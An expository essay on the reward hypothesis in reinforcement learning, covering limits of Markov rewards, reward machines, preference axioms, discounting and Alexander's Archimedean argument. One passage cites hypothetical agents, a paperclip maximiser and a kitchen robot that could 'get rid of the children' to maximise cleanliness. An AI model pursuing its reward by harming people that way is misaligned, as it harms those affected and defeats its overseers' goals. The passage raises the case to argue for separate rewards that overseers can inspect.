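An agent that maximizes expected total reward prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. A more cautious designer can score the total reward with a concave function, so that each extra unit adds less to the score. With the square root, the certain 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66.

Skalse and Abate ask whether another Markov reward could have returns equal to these scores. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This rules out square roots, logarithms and the other usual ways to model risk aversion.

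The reason is easiest to see if the agent may already have collected some reward. Suppose it has 100 when it faces the choice in the last step of an undiscounted task. Taking the certain 5 scores √105 ≈ 10.25, while the gamble averages (√100 + √111)/2 ≈ 10.27, so the agent should gamble. If it has nothing, it should take the 5. If the agent reaches the same state in both cases, a Markov reward gives each option the same value in both, so it can't favour the right choice each time.

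The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment makes impossible. If each state can be reached by only one path, the state determines how much the agent has collected, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a Markov reward can then express risk aversion. They set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment.

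They also leave open whether the bound of 0.5 on the discount factor is necessary, though some bound is. With a discount factor of 0.1, three actions with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 rank all trajectories exactly as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 do, because the first difference in reward between two trajectories outweighs all later differences combined. But neither return is a multiple of the other plus a constant.

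### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what is possible as well as what happens. Their main example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state, whether or not the agent ever does. They formalize such tasks with a reward that may depend on the environment's transition probabilities in addition to the state and action.

Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step it spends in a room it cannot leave. In one building the door of the west room locks behind it, and in another the door of the east room does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from entering the west room and staying there, counted from the moment of entry, is −10 in the first building and 0 in the second. For the east room, the two returns are swapped. But a robot that enters the west room and stays there sees and does the same things in both buildings, and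 so does one that enters the east room and stays. A reward on the current state and action must therefore rank the two policies the same way in both buildings, and the ranking is wrong in at least one of them.

By the general theorem, an ordinary reward can reproduce a modal task in any one environment, but no single reward does so in all environments unless the task is vacuous. The second half is true by definition, since Skalse and Abate call a modal task vacuous when one ordinary reward works in every environment. That half matters only if some useful tasks are not vacuous, and the example of the two buildings shows that this task is not. A designer who knows the building can list the rooms to avoid. Skalse and Abate reply that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments nobody has mapped, which is a reasonable objection for a robot entering unfamiliar buildings but a weaker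 one for a board game.

### What memory restores

In the two-room example, a reward can express the task if the state consists of the room and the last button pressed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for pressing a different button from the last one gives AB and BA a return of 9, and AA and BB a return of 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Abel and others resolved the counterexample in 2022 with a simple construction of new states.

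Adding memory to the state also helps express tasks that involve risk, but it can require many more states because the state has to include the total reward so far. If a task has 100 steps with whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, the total can take 1,001 values, so there may be up to 1,001 times as many states. An agent that learns about each state separately has to learn the same things again for each total.

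The most general remedy is a history-based reward. The designer assigns a value u to every finite history, and at each step the agent receives the change in u. The intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so without discounting the total reward is the value of the final history minus that of the empty one. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward generally requires complete memory, which a bounded agent or observer may not have. Even with two buttons, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

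A reward machine lets the reward depend on a limited record of what has happened so far. It has a finite set of internal states and moves between them as the agent acts, and the reward depends on its current internal state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task in which the agent must collect ore and then take it to a marketplace, for a reward of 1 if it has gold and 1.1 if it has platinum. The machine tracks what the agent has collected, and ordinary learning algorithms can treat the agent's position and the machine's state together as a single state. The more information the machine has to store, the more states it needs. Ten independent yes-or-no facts require 1,024 machine states, each of which can occur with every state of the environment.

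*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* extends classical reward machines because they can't reproduce noisy rewards. This limitation matters when a machine has to match the rewards an agent observes. It doesn't restrict which tasks a designer can express, because replacing a noisy reward with its average leaves every expected return unchanged.

Adding memory doesn't resolve the other two counterexamples. The agent that serves two users acts only once, so it has no earlier history. The robot that enters a room and stays there has the same history in both buildings, so even a reward that depends on the entire history must be the same in both. The first failure comes from scoring policies by the expected total of a scalar reward, and the second from requiring one reward to work in every environment.

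### Other ways to specify a task

An agent can learn tasks that no Markov reward expresses if it uses a different algorithm. Skalse and Abate cite existing methods for multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks and some modal tasks. They also sketch a method for a wider class of modal tasks, but have not implemented it. In this method, the agent also learns to estimate how easily it could return to the start, and uses the estimate in its reward.

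*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. In the paper's definition, one formalism can express a second if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the second can. One ordering that the first can't produce, in one environment, is therefore enough to show that it can't express the second. The paper considers only policies without memory, including randomised ones. The table shows five of the formalisms and a task that suits each.

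| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A task that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted total of rewards that can depend on a finite memory | Press the button that matches an earlier light |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical formula about the whole trajectory is true | Reach the exit eventually and never enter the fire |
| Limit average reward | Long-run average reward per step | Keep a factory's output high for years, whatever the start-up costs |
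| Regularised reward | Expected discounted reward minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities | Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any chosen function of the expected discounted return | Keep the expected return as close to 5 as possible |

Subramani and colleagues prove that each of these five can express a task that the other four can't. Giving up Markov rewards for one of them therefore removes some limits and may introduce others. Some of the 17 formalisms, such as a ranking of all policies by preference, can express every task that the rest can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these more expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general. The choice of formalism also affects systems that learn a reward from human judgements, because many of them are built on the assumption that the reward is Markov.

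### Should behaviour define the goal?

Abel and colleagues give another, less convincing counterexample for sets of acceptable policies. The only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. A policy that differs only in that action leads to exactly the same events, so it has the same return, and no reward can rank it lower.

Bowling and colleagues argue that this failure comes from defining a goal by behaviour. They instead define goals as preferences over histories, or over probability distributions of histories, without reference to any environment. Two policies that produce the same histories are then equally good, and the counterexample disappears. They also object that an agent whose goal is already a policy only has to carry out that policy or restate it in another form, and they think intelligence should involve more computation than that.

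The objection holds for the unreachable state but not for the two-room task. A designer can prefer histories in which the agent presses different buttons without mentioning policies, and Abel and colleagues' third kind of task is already an ordering of trajectories. Bowling and colleagues themselves explain this counterexample differently, as a violation of an axiom that Markov rewards require. The axiom implies that an earlier step must not reverse the preference between two continuations, but here the designer prefers B next if the agent has pressed A, and A next if it has pressed B.

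Skalse and Abate's reason for ranking policies is also a good reply to the objection, although they don't address it directly. Someone who trains a robot has to use whatever imperfect policy the training finds, so they will want the reward to rank the better of two imperfect policies higher. Skalse and Abate's multi-objective rankings also don't depend on what a policy would do in states it never reaches, because they compare policies only by expected returns. Bowling and colleagues' axioms still exclude the coin flip between the two users, since they don't allow a lottery between two equally good outcomes to be better than both. But a parent with two children and one last piece of cake may well think that tossing a coin for it is better than giving it to either child.

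## What must hold of a goal for a single number per step to capture it?

The axioms that exclude the two-room task and the coin flip between two users come from an attempt to settle the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar (single-number) reward. If he is right, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

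Sutton's sentence is too informal to prove or refute, so Bowling and colleagues first make it precise with four assumptions and then prove which goals satisfy it.

### What the hypothesis means

- A goal is a preference relation over probability distributions of finite histories.
- One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the distribution of histories it produces is always at least as good.
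- Maximising reward means maximising an expected discounted sum, in which both the reward and the discount factor may depend on the latest observation and action. One policy again counts as at least as good if its sum is at least as high from some length onwards.
- The hypothesis is true if, for every goal, some reward function and discount function rank policies exactly as the goal does.

A variable discount factor lets one formula cover several cases. A constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a constant of 1 gives the undiscounted total, and a factor of 0 ends an episode. The formula also covers average reward, since a policy with a higher average must eventually have a higher total. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Silviu Pitis, argues that no fixed discount factor can capture every rational preference.

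Comparing running totals "from some length onwards" is one of several ways to deal with endless histories, and it leaves some policies unranked. If one policy's running total alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and another's alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, neither stays ahead.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found the conditions under which a person's preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) amount to maximising an expected number.

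- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Someone who is equally happy with soup or salad for lunch satisfies this axiom, but someone who has no view at all on how they compare does not.
- Transitivity: if soup is at least as good as salad, and salad at least as good as a sandwich, then soup is at least as good as a sandwich. No numbers could represent a strict preference that went round in a circle.
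- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. If the café may be closed, and lunch will then be a sandwich in any case, someone who prefers soup to salad should still plan to order soup.
- Continuity: if soup is best and a sandwich worst, some gamble between soup and a sandwich is exactly as good as a certain salad.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin that decides between the branches but has not revealed the result. On one branch the choice makes no difference, and on the other the original preference applies.

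Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. An outcome's utility can be found from a gamble that is exactly as good as getting that outcome for certain. For example, if soup has utility 1, a sandwich has utility 0, and a guaranteed salad is as good as a 70% chance of soup and a 30% chance of a sandwich, then salad has utility 0.7. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that without the continuity axiom, the utility may have to be a vector.

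When the outcomes are histories, these four axioms already provide a scalar reward. If h·t is the history h followed by the step t, the reward for that step is the change in utility,

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

This is the history-based reward that can express the two-room task.

### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. It requires that placing a step t before every history in two lotteries multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of lotteries.

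Preferences contain no numbers, so Bowling and colleagues need a way to compare differences without them. If A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), and hence u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). An equal chance of A or D is then exactly as good as an equal chance of B or C. Unequal chances express a multiple in the same way. The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, states that these two lotteries are equally good for all A and B:

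- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

Suppose u(A) = 10, u(B) = 4 and γ(t) = 0.5, and step t has a reward of 1. Then u(t·A) = 1 + 5 = 6 and u(t·B) = 1 + 2 = 3, so placing t first shrinks the gap between A and B from 6 to 3. The probabilities in the axiom are 2/3 and 1/3. The expected utility is (2 × 6 + 4)/3 = 16/3 for the first lottery and (2 × 3 + 10)/3 = 16/3 for the second. If u(t·B) were 4 instead, the gap would shrink to 2, the second lottery would have an expected utility of 6, and the axiom would fail for this γ.

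With γ(t) = 1, the axiom concerns pure delay. Suppose a coin flip decides whether someone goes to a concert or to the dentist, and one of the two must be preceded by a ten-minute wait. The axiom requires that the person not care which one the wait precedes.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function with u = 0 for the empty history and

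u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The proof is short. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. In the axiom, let A be a history h and B the empty history. The first lottery is then worth u(t·h)/(1 + γ(t)) and the second (r(t) + γ(t)u(h))/(1 + γ(t)). Multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula. Applying it repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

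which is a discounted sum of rewards that each depend on one step.

The same approach yields the reward from a person's answers to comparisons. Answers to break-even questions give the utility of doing t once, which is r(t), and of doing it twice, which is (1 + γ(t))r(t). If these utilities are 2 and 3, the discount factor γ(t) is 0.5. If r(t) is 0, the second step must differ from t, because repeating t has a utility of 0 whatever γ(t) is.

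Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier derived nearly the same formula from a seemingly weaker axiom, memorylessness, which requires only that A is at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B. This axiom constrains only the order of preference, but it applies to lotteries, and two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. The utility of t·A must therefore be a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility of A. The multiple can exceed 1, which makes later rewards count for more, but it cannot be 0. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the multiple at 1 and produces the plain sum of rewards.

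If the goal belongs to a designer, Bowling and colleagues apply the axioms to what the designer observes, so the steps in the theorem need not be the agent's own observations. On the lamp machine, suppose the designer has a log that shows each press beside the earlier colour. The designer can then reward matching based on the latest log entry, even though the agent could not work out that reward from its current observation.

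### Independence, risk and constraints

The theorem is an equivalence, so anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, intentionally or not. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas, but say it hardly deserves the name, since it was meant to organise thinking about goals and led to many of the field's successes. They conclude that designers should know what each axiom excludes and be open to other ways of describing goals.

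One of their examples is the paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a simple version, many people prefer a certain 3,000 euros to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option, so these people violate independence. Bowling and colleagues answer such findings by separating goals from behaviour, since people may pursue a rational goal badly. That reply works for people who would correct their choices on reflection, but not for those who would stand by them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, suggests that people may have reason to stand by them because they often judge what happened partly by what could have happened, so ending up with nothing is worse for someone who turned down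 a certain 3,000.

Designers can also violate independence by penalising variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the score is the mean of the total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. The agent therefore has to remember the first reward to act optimally. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a violation of the fifth axiom and recommend adding memory to the state.

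Memory is enough to make the best policy optimal, but not to reproduce the whole ranking. A certain total of 2 scores higher than a certain total of 1. If each is mixed equally with a certain total of 1, the first becomes an even gamble between 2 and 1, which scores 0.75, while the second still scores 1. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no utility function over histories represents this goal.

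Constraints on averages lead to similar reversals. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average.

| Plan | Parcels | Energy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Long route | 10 | 14 | No |
| Half short route, half staying in (0 parcels, 2 units) | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Half long route, half staying in | 5 | 8 | Yes |

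The short route is better than the long one, but the order reverses when each is mixed with staying in. The best plan is to take the long route a third of the time and the short route otherwise, which delivers 7.33 parcels on average and uses exactly 10 units. Continuity also fails. The best plan ranks above the short route, and the short route above the long one, but mixing any more of the long route into the best plan breaks the limit. No mixture of the best plan and the long route is therefore exactly as good as the short route.

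Bowling and colleagues consider such goals suspect because they also violate a weaker principle, that the better way to continue after an event should not change once the event is certain. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of having to stay in. Under such a goal, it should plan to take the long route if it can go out, but prefer the short one once it learns that it can. This looks irrational for a single robot on a single day. It makes more sense for the manager of 100 robots with a shared energy budget, who cares about the average because half the fleet really will stay in.

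Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use biology to reply to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan. They accept the theorem and concede that having several drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. They object that drives work like constraints, since too much heat or too little water is fatal. An animal that gathers food within a fixed budget of risk would violate independence, and its best policy might have to be random, whereas maximising a scalar reward never requires randomness. But lethal limits do not imply that animals have such a budget, because an animal could instead trade food against the probability of death. A utility function that gives a low value to every history in which the animal dies would represent that goal.

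### Completeness and incomparable values

Philosophers who doubt completeness distinguish being indifferent between two things from being unable to compare them. A small improvement to one of them usually reveals the difference. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take the one whose salary rises by 100 euros, but someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music may be just as undecided after the same rise in one of the salaries.

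Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan apply this doubt to values such as happiness and justice, and to experiences such as walking on the beach and eating breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A formal treatment is still possible without the completeness axiom, since Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without it in 1962.

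An agent must still act when its designer has no preference between the options. A scalar reward determines how every pair of options compares, including pairs the designer left open, and the agent acts on the result as if the designer had intended it. This objection is therefore strongest when someone other than the designer is affected by the choice, and weakest when any of the incomparable options would be acceptable.

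Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness fails for the ultimate goal of living things, which they take to be persisting long enough to replicate. Their reasons are that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, neither of which is better than the other, and that it selects for being viable rather than for being the best. However, the completeness axiom concerns one agent's preferences over its own histories, so it does not require a ranking of species. The goal of staying viable also satisfies the axiom, because it can be represented by a utility of 1 for every history in which the organism survives and 0 for every other history.

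### Objectives with different discount factors

Violating only the fifth axiom is less serious than violating any of the first four. A goal that satisfies the first four has a utility function over histories, so a history-based reward can capture it, given enough memory. More memory doesn't help if a goal violates independence or completeness, because such a goal has no utility function.

The two-room task violates the fifth axiom because the first press reverses the preference between the two buttons. Pitis shows that combining two ordinary objectives can also reverse a preference. For example, suppose someone values play at 0.5 per day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work at 0.3 per day with a discount factor of 0.9, and adds the two values.

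| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, and puts off work again. If this happens every day, the person ends up following the worst plan in the table.

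Always working is worth 0.20 less than playing once and then working. If a day of play is added before each, the first option becomes worth 0.02 more than the second. To turn a difference of −0.20 into 0.02, the factor γ for that day would have to be −0.1, but the axiom does not allow a negative factor.

Pitis proves in general that a Markov reward can combine objectives only if their discount factors are equal. The proof assumes that each objective and their combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that today's preferences about tomorrow agree with tomorrow's, and that plans equally good under every objective are equally good under the combination. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with fixed weights. When two plans differ only in the value of work, the combination must discount that difference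 as the work objective does, by a factor of 0.9 per day, but when they differ only in the value of play, it must use a factor of 0.5. No single discount factor can equal both, so a Markov reward can't combine these two objectives.

Letting the weights change with the history fixes this. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person now keeps to the plan. The agent stores one extra number per objective instead of a full record of the past. Because both discount factors are constant here, it could just count the days.

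The remedy also sets all later weights according to the first day's preferences. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3% of its original value, however much the person then wants to play. Pitis thinks this unfair to later decision makers, especially if they belong to later generations, and suggests letting the weights drift back towards current preferences. In a numerical example where the taste for play changes over time, a slow drift lowers the first decision maker's value only from 3.200 to 3.198, and later behaviour still adapts. Pitis also leaves open whether all objectives ought to share one correct discount factor, in which case the impossibility would not arise.

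### Is reward enough for intelligence?

*Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, proposes that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim differs from Sutton's hypothesis because it concerns the abilities an agent would develop while maximising a reward, rather than the goals a reward can express. In one of the paper's examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, and to collect more it might learn about tides, invent tools or found a company. It could become very intelligent without having a goal that anyone would choose. The five axioms therefore do not determine whether Silver and colleagues are right.

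Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent agents must balance conflicting objectives and should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective. One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise has a weighted sum of 4, and one of the other options always has a weighted sum of at least 5. This argument applies only to weighted sums, since a scalar reward equal to the lower of the two scores would favour the compromise. Scalar rewards fail when the designer cares about the lower of two expected returns, as with the coin flip between two users.

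They also argue that an agent that receives separate rewards for speed and safety can learn about both at once and adapt quickly if its user's priorities change. An agent that has only seen a fixed combination of the two rewards has no basis for separating them. Vector rewards therefore have a practical advantage even when a scalar reward can express the current goal.

Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and basic language use. They also describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness, and producing animals with many drives. An agent trained on one reward might likewise develop several internal objectives, though they think it more practical to design these explicitly. These concessions are largely compatible with Silver and colleagues' central claim, at least as a claim about what is possible.

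The case against scalar reward is stronger on safety. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects to another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot that has to develop social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. The robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the children. Separate rewards would let an overseer see which objective the robot had sacrificed and change the balance, but only if someone had included the children's welfare among the objectives.

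## Are real numbers rich enough to serve as rewards?

The continuity axiom allows a single real number to represent a utility. Someone who would not accept any added risk of a patient's death for any amount of comfort violates this axiom. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) raises a related objection without using lotteries or preference axioms. He argues that some tasks have a structure that real numbers cannot reproduce, and concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can take on the full range of human intellectual tasks.

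Alexander gives the analogy of a physicist who knows only the whole numbers and has to measure a rod between 1 and 2 units long. Any length she records will be misleading. He thinks designers who write down real-valued rewards can end up in the same position.

### Significant improvements

The argument needs a collection whose elements can be compared, but not necessarily added or multiplied. Alexander defines a significantly-ordered structure as a collection with a relation ≪, read as "significantly less than". The structure is Archimedean if every infinite sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … eventually overtakes every element y, meaning that y ≪ xᵢ for some i. For example, heights are Archimedean if "significantly less" means "less by at least a centimetre", since a tower that grows by a centimetre a day will eventually pass any mountain.

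A function f that gives each thing a real number accurately measures the structure if there is a fixed gap r > 0 such that, for all x and y,

x ≪ y if and only if f(x) ≤ f(y) − r

Alexander's main result, Proposition 5, is that no function accurately measures a structure that isn't Archimedean. If f accurately measures a structure, then each step in an endless series of significant improvements x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … adds at least r to the value of f, so f(xᵢ) is at least f(x₀) + ir. For any y, this exceeds f(y) + r once i is large enough, and then y ≪ xᵢ. The structure is therefore Archimedean. For example, if r = 1, f(x₀) = 0 and f(y) = 1,000, then f(x₁₀₀₁) is at least 1,001, so y is significantly less than x₁₀₀₁.

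Some structures in mathematics are not Archimedean. Algorithms that take n, n², n³, … steps on an input of size n get significantly slower each time, but an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is slower than all of them. Alexander relies mainly on logical theories. Let x₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and let each later theory xᵢ₊₁ be xᵢ plus the statement that xᵢ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, xᵢ cannot prove its own consistency, so each theory is stronger than the last. If y is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that all the xᵢ are consistent together, then y is significantly stronger than every xᵢ.

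Suppose an agent types up theories, and an audience applauds each one according to its strength, or throws tomatoes if it is inconsistent. No real-valued reward can give each theory in the series significantly more than the one before and also give y significantly more than all of them.

Alexander anticipates the objection that no program can judge the strength of every theory. He modifies the task so that the agent must submit each theory with a proof in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, that the theory is consistent. He also considers the objection that the task is contrived, and replies that the programs in the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable are contrived too.

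### From the theorem to general intelligence

The rest of the argument is informal. An AGI should be able to understand and attempt the task with the theories, even if it does badly. Real-valued rewards cannot represent the task accurately, so traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce an AGI.

Alexander's comparison with the halting problem is a good defence of the example, but not of the conclusion about AGI. One contrived task is enough to refute the claim that real numbers accurately measure success in every task, just as one contrived program is enough to refute the claim that an algorithm decides halting for every program. The conclusion about AGI concerns what an agent can become able to do, so it also needs the premise that an agent can't attempt a task unless its own reward accurately measures success in that task.

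This premise is doubtful, because an agent can acquire abilities that its reward doesn't describe, as the imagined pebble collector does when it learns about tides. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 1 whenever it carries out a user's instructions satisfactorily, and a user might ask it for the strongest theory it can find. The reward would not distinguish a strong theory from a slightly stronger one, but the agent could still understand the request and do its best. Similarly, students who receive marks out of 100 sometimes work on problems whose difficulty no mark reflects.

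### What depends on the fixed gap

The proof uses the fixed gap r at every step. If f only has to preserve the order, real numbers are sufficient for the theories. For example, f can be defined by f(xᵢ) = 1 − 2⁻ⁱ and f(y) = 1. The series then has the values 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, all below the value of y. An agent that knew these rewards would choose the stronger theory every time.

Real numbers can reproduce any ranking of the texts an agent can type, because there are only countably many finite texts. Scott and Suppes (1958) explain in *Foundational aspects of theories of measurement* that Cantor proved this for any ranking of countably many things. They also show that it can fail for larger collections. Their example ranks all pairs of real numbers by their first entry and breaks ties by the second. If a real-valued function f preserved this order, each real number a would have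 its own interval, from f(a, 0) to f(a, 1), and none of these intervals would overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

Without a fixed gap, though, the differences between rewards shrink, and an agent has to detect them through noise. The number of samples needed to tell two averages apart grows with the inverse square of their difference. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, telling x₁₀ from x₁₁ takes on the order of four million samples, and each further step takes four times as many. A computer that stores rewards as standard 64-bit numbers rounds the reward for x₅₄ to exactly 1, the reward for y. Alexander similarly argues that if intelligence isn't Archimedean, real-valued intelligence test scores must level off at the top, and small measurement errors will eventually outweigh the differences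 between people.

Measurement theorists had studied the fixed gap long before Alexander. In the 1950s the psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders to describe noticeable differences. A listener may be unable to tell tone 1 from tone 2, or tone 2 from tone 3, but clearly hear that tone 3 is higher than tone 1. Scott and Suppes proved that every finite semiorder has a numerical scale on which one thing is noticeably greater than another exactly when its number is more than 1 higher. Their method works upwards from 0, placing each item more than 1 above everything it noticeably exceeds and at most 1 above everything it can't be distinguished from. The three tones get the numbers 0, 1/2 and 4/3.

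The trap therefore can't arise in a finite collection of theories in which each is significantly stronger than the last. If an agent can type at most a million characters, it can produce only finitely many theories, and a reward with a fixed gap exists for any such series. The rewards might have to be enormous, because the number of theories is.

A finite collection can also fail to have an accurate measure when its ordering is incomplete. *Limits of interval orders and semiorders* (2011) defines semiorders as partial orders that avoid two patterns. One is a chain a ≪ b ≪ c with a fourth element d that is not comparable to any of them. A scale with a fixed gap r can't represent this pattern, because c is at least 2r above a, so d must be at least r away from one of the two and therefore comparable to it. The person who can't decide between careers in law and music has preferences that fit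 this pattern if three jobs in law differ only in salary.

Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that the theorem of Scott and Suppes does not extend to countably infinite sets. *Partial representations of orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) gives a known necessary condition for a fixed-gap scale, which is that no endless rising series stays below some element and no endless falling series stays above one. For semiorders, the first part is Alexander's Archimedean condition. His definition omits the second part, although one of his examples needs it. He imagines a robotic surgeon with an endless series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. If these were the surgeon's only options, there would be no endless series of improvements, so the structure would count as Archimedean. It would still have no accurate measure, because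 the proof also works for falling series.

Estevan's *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (2020) restates a theorem that a semiorder of the type he calls typical has a fixed-gap scale if and only if it satisfies both parts of this condition and a separability requirement. Proposition 5 is therefore close to an established result in measurement theory, and Alexander's contribution is to apply it to rewards.

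### The red button and the blue button

Alexander uses an environment with two buttons to argue against replacing an infinite reward with a very large one. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward, ω, on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and every later power of two, and nothing on the other presses. The agent should keep pressing blue, because one infinite reward is worth more than all the red-button rewards it gives up during any finite wait.

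Suppose the designer uses 1,000,000 in place of ω. After the 524,288th blue press, the next reward is another 524,288 presses away. Pressing red during that time would yield only 524,288, so blue is still better. After the 1,048,576th (2²⁰th) press, the next reward is 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing red would give 1,048,576 compared with blue's 1,000,000. All later waits are longer, so an agent that maximises its total reward switches to red permanently.

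The substitute fails much sooner with discounting, which this calculation ignores. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing red forever is worth 100. After the 1,024th blue press, the next reward of 1,000,000 is so far away that it is worth only about 34. An infinite reward would still be infinite after discounting, so the agent would keep waiting.

The designer could let the reward grow, for instance by giving a reward of 1,000,000 × 2ʲ for press number 2ʲ. Each wait then yields an average of 2,000,000 per press, and blue stays better at every stage if there is no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward would have to grow faster. Alexander objects that this amounts to building the right actions into the reward function, which is possible only because the environment is so simple. He thinks such careful engineering would become intractable in environments where an AGI would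 be useful.

The objection has some force, since the designer has to know how long the waits are to choose growing rewards, but not to write down ω. Skalse and Abate similarly object to rewards that require a map of the environment. But the reply also changes the claim. The example shows that no fixed finite reward can replace ω when the waits have no upper limit, and that suitable rewards may be hard to find. It doesn't show that real-valued rewards can't produce the right behaviour, because the growing rewards are all real numbers.

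### When a large penalty is enough

In a finite MDP, a large enough finite penalty can make an agent act as if one objective had strict priority. Suppose safety, measured as the probability of avoiding a disaster, comes first, and a second return matters only for choosing between equally safe policies. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between them. If that difference is 0.001 and the policies' second returns differ by at most 50, the designer can multiply safety by any weight above 50,000 and add the second return. The safer of two policies then gains more than 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 from the safety term, which outweighs any loss in the second return.

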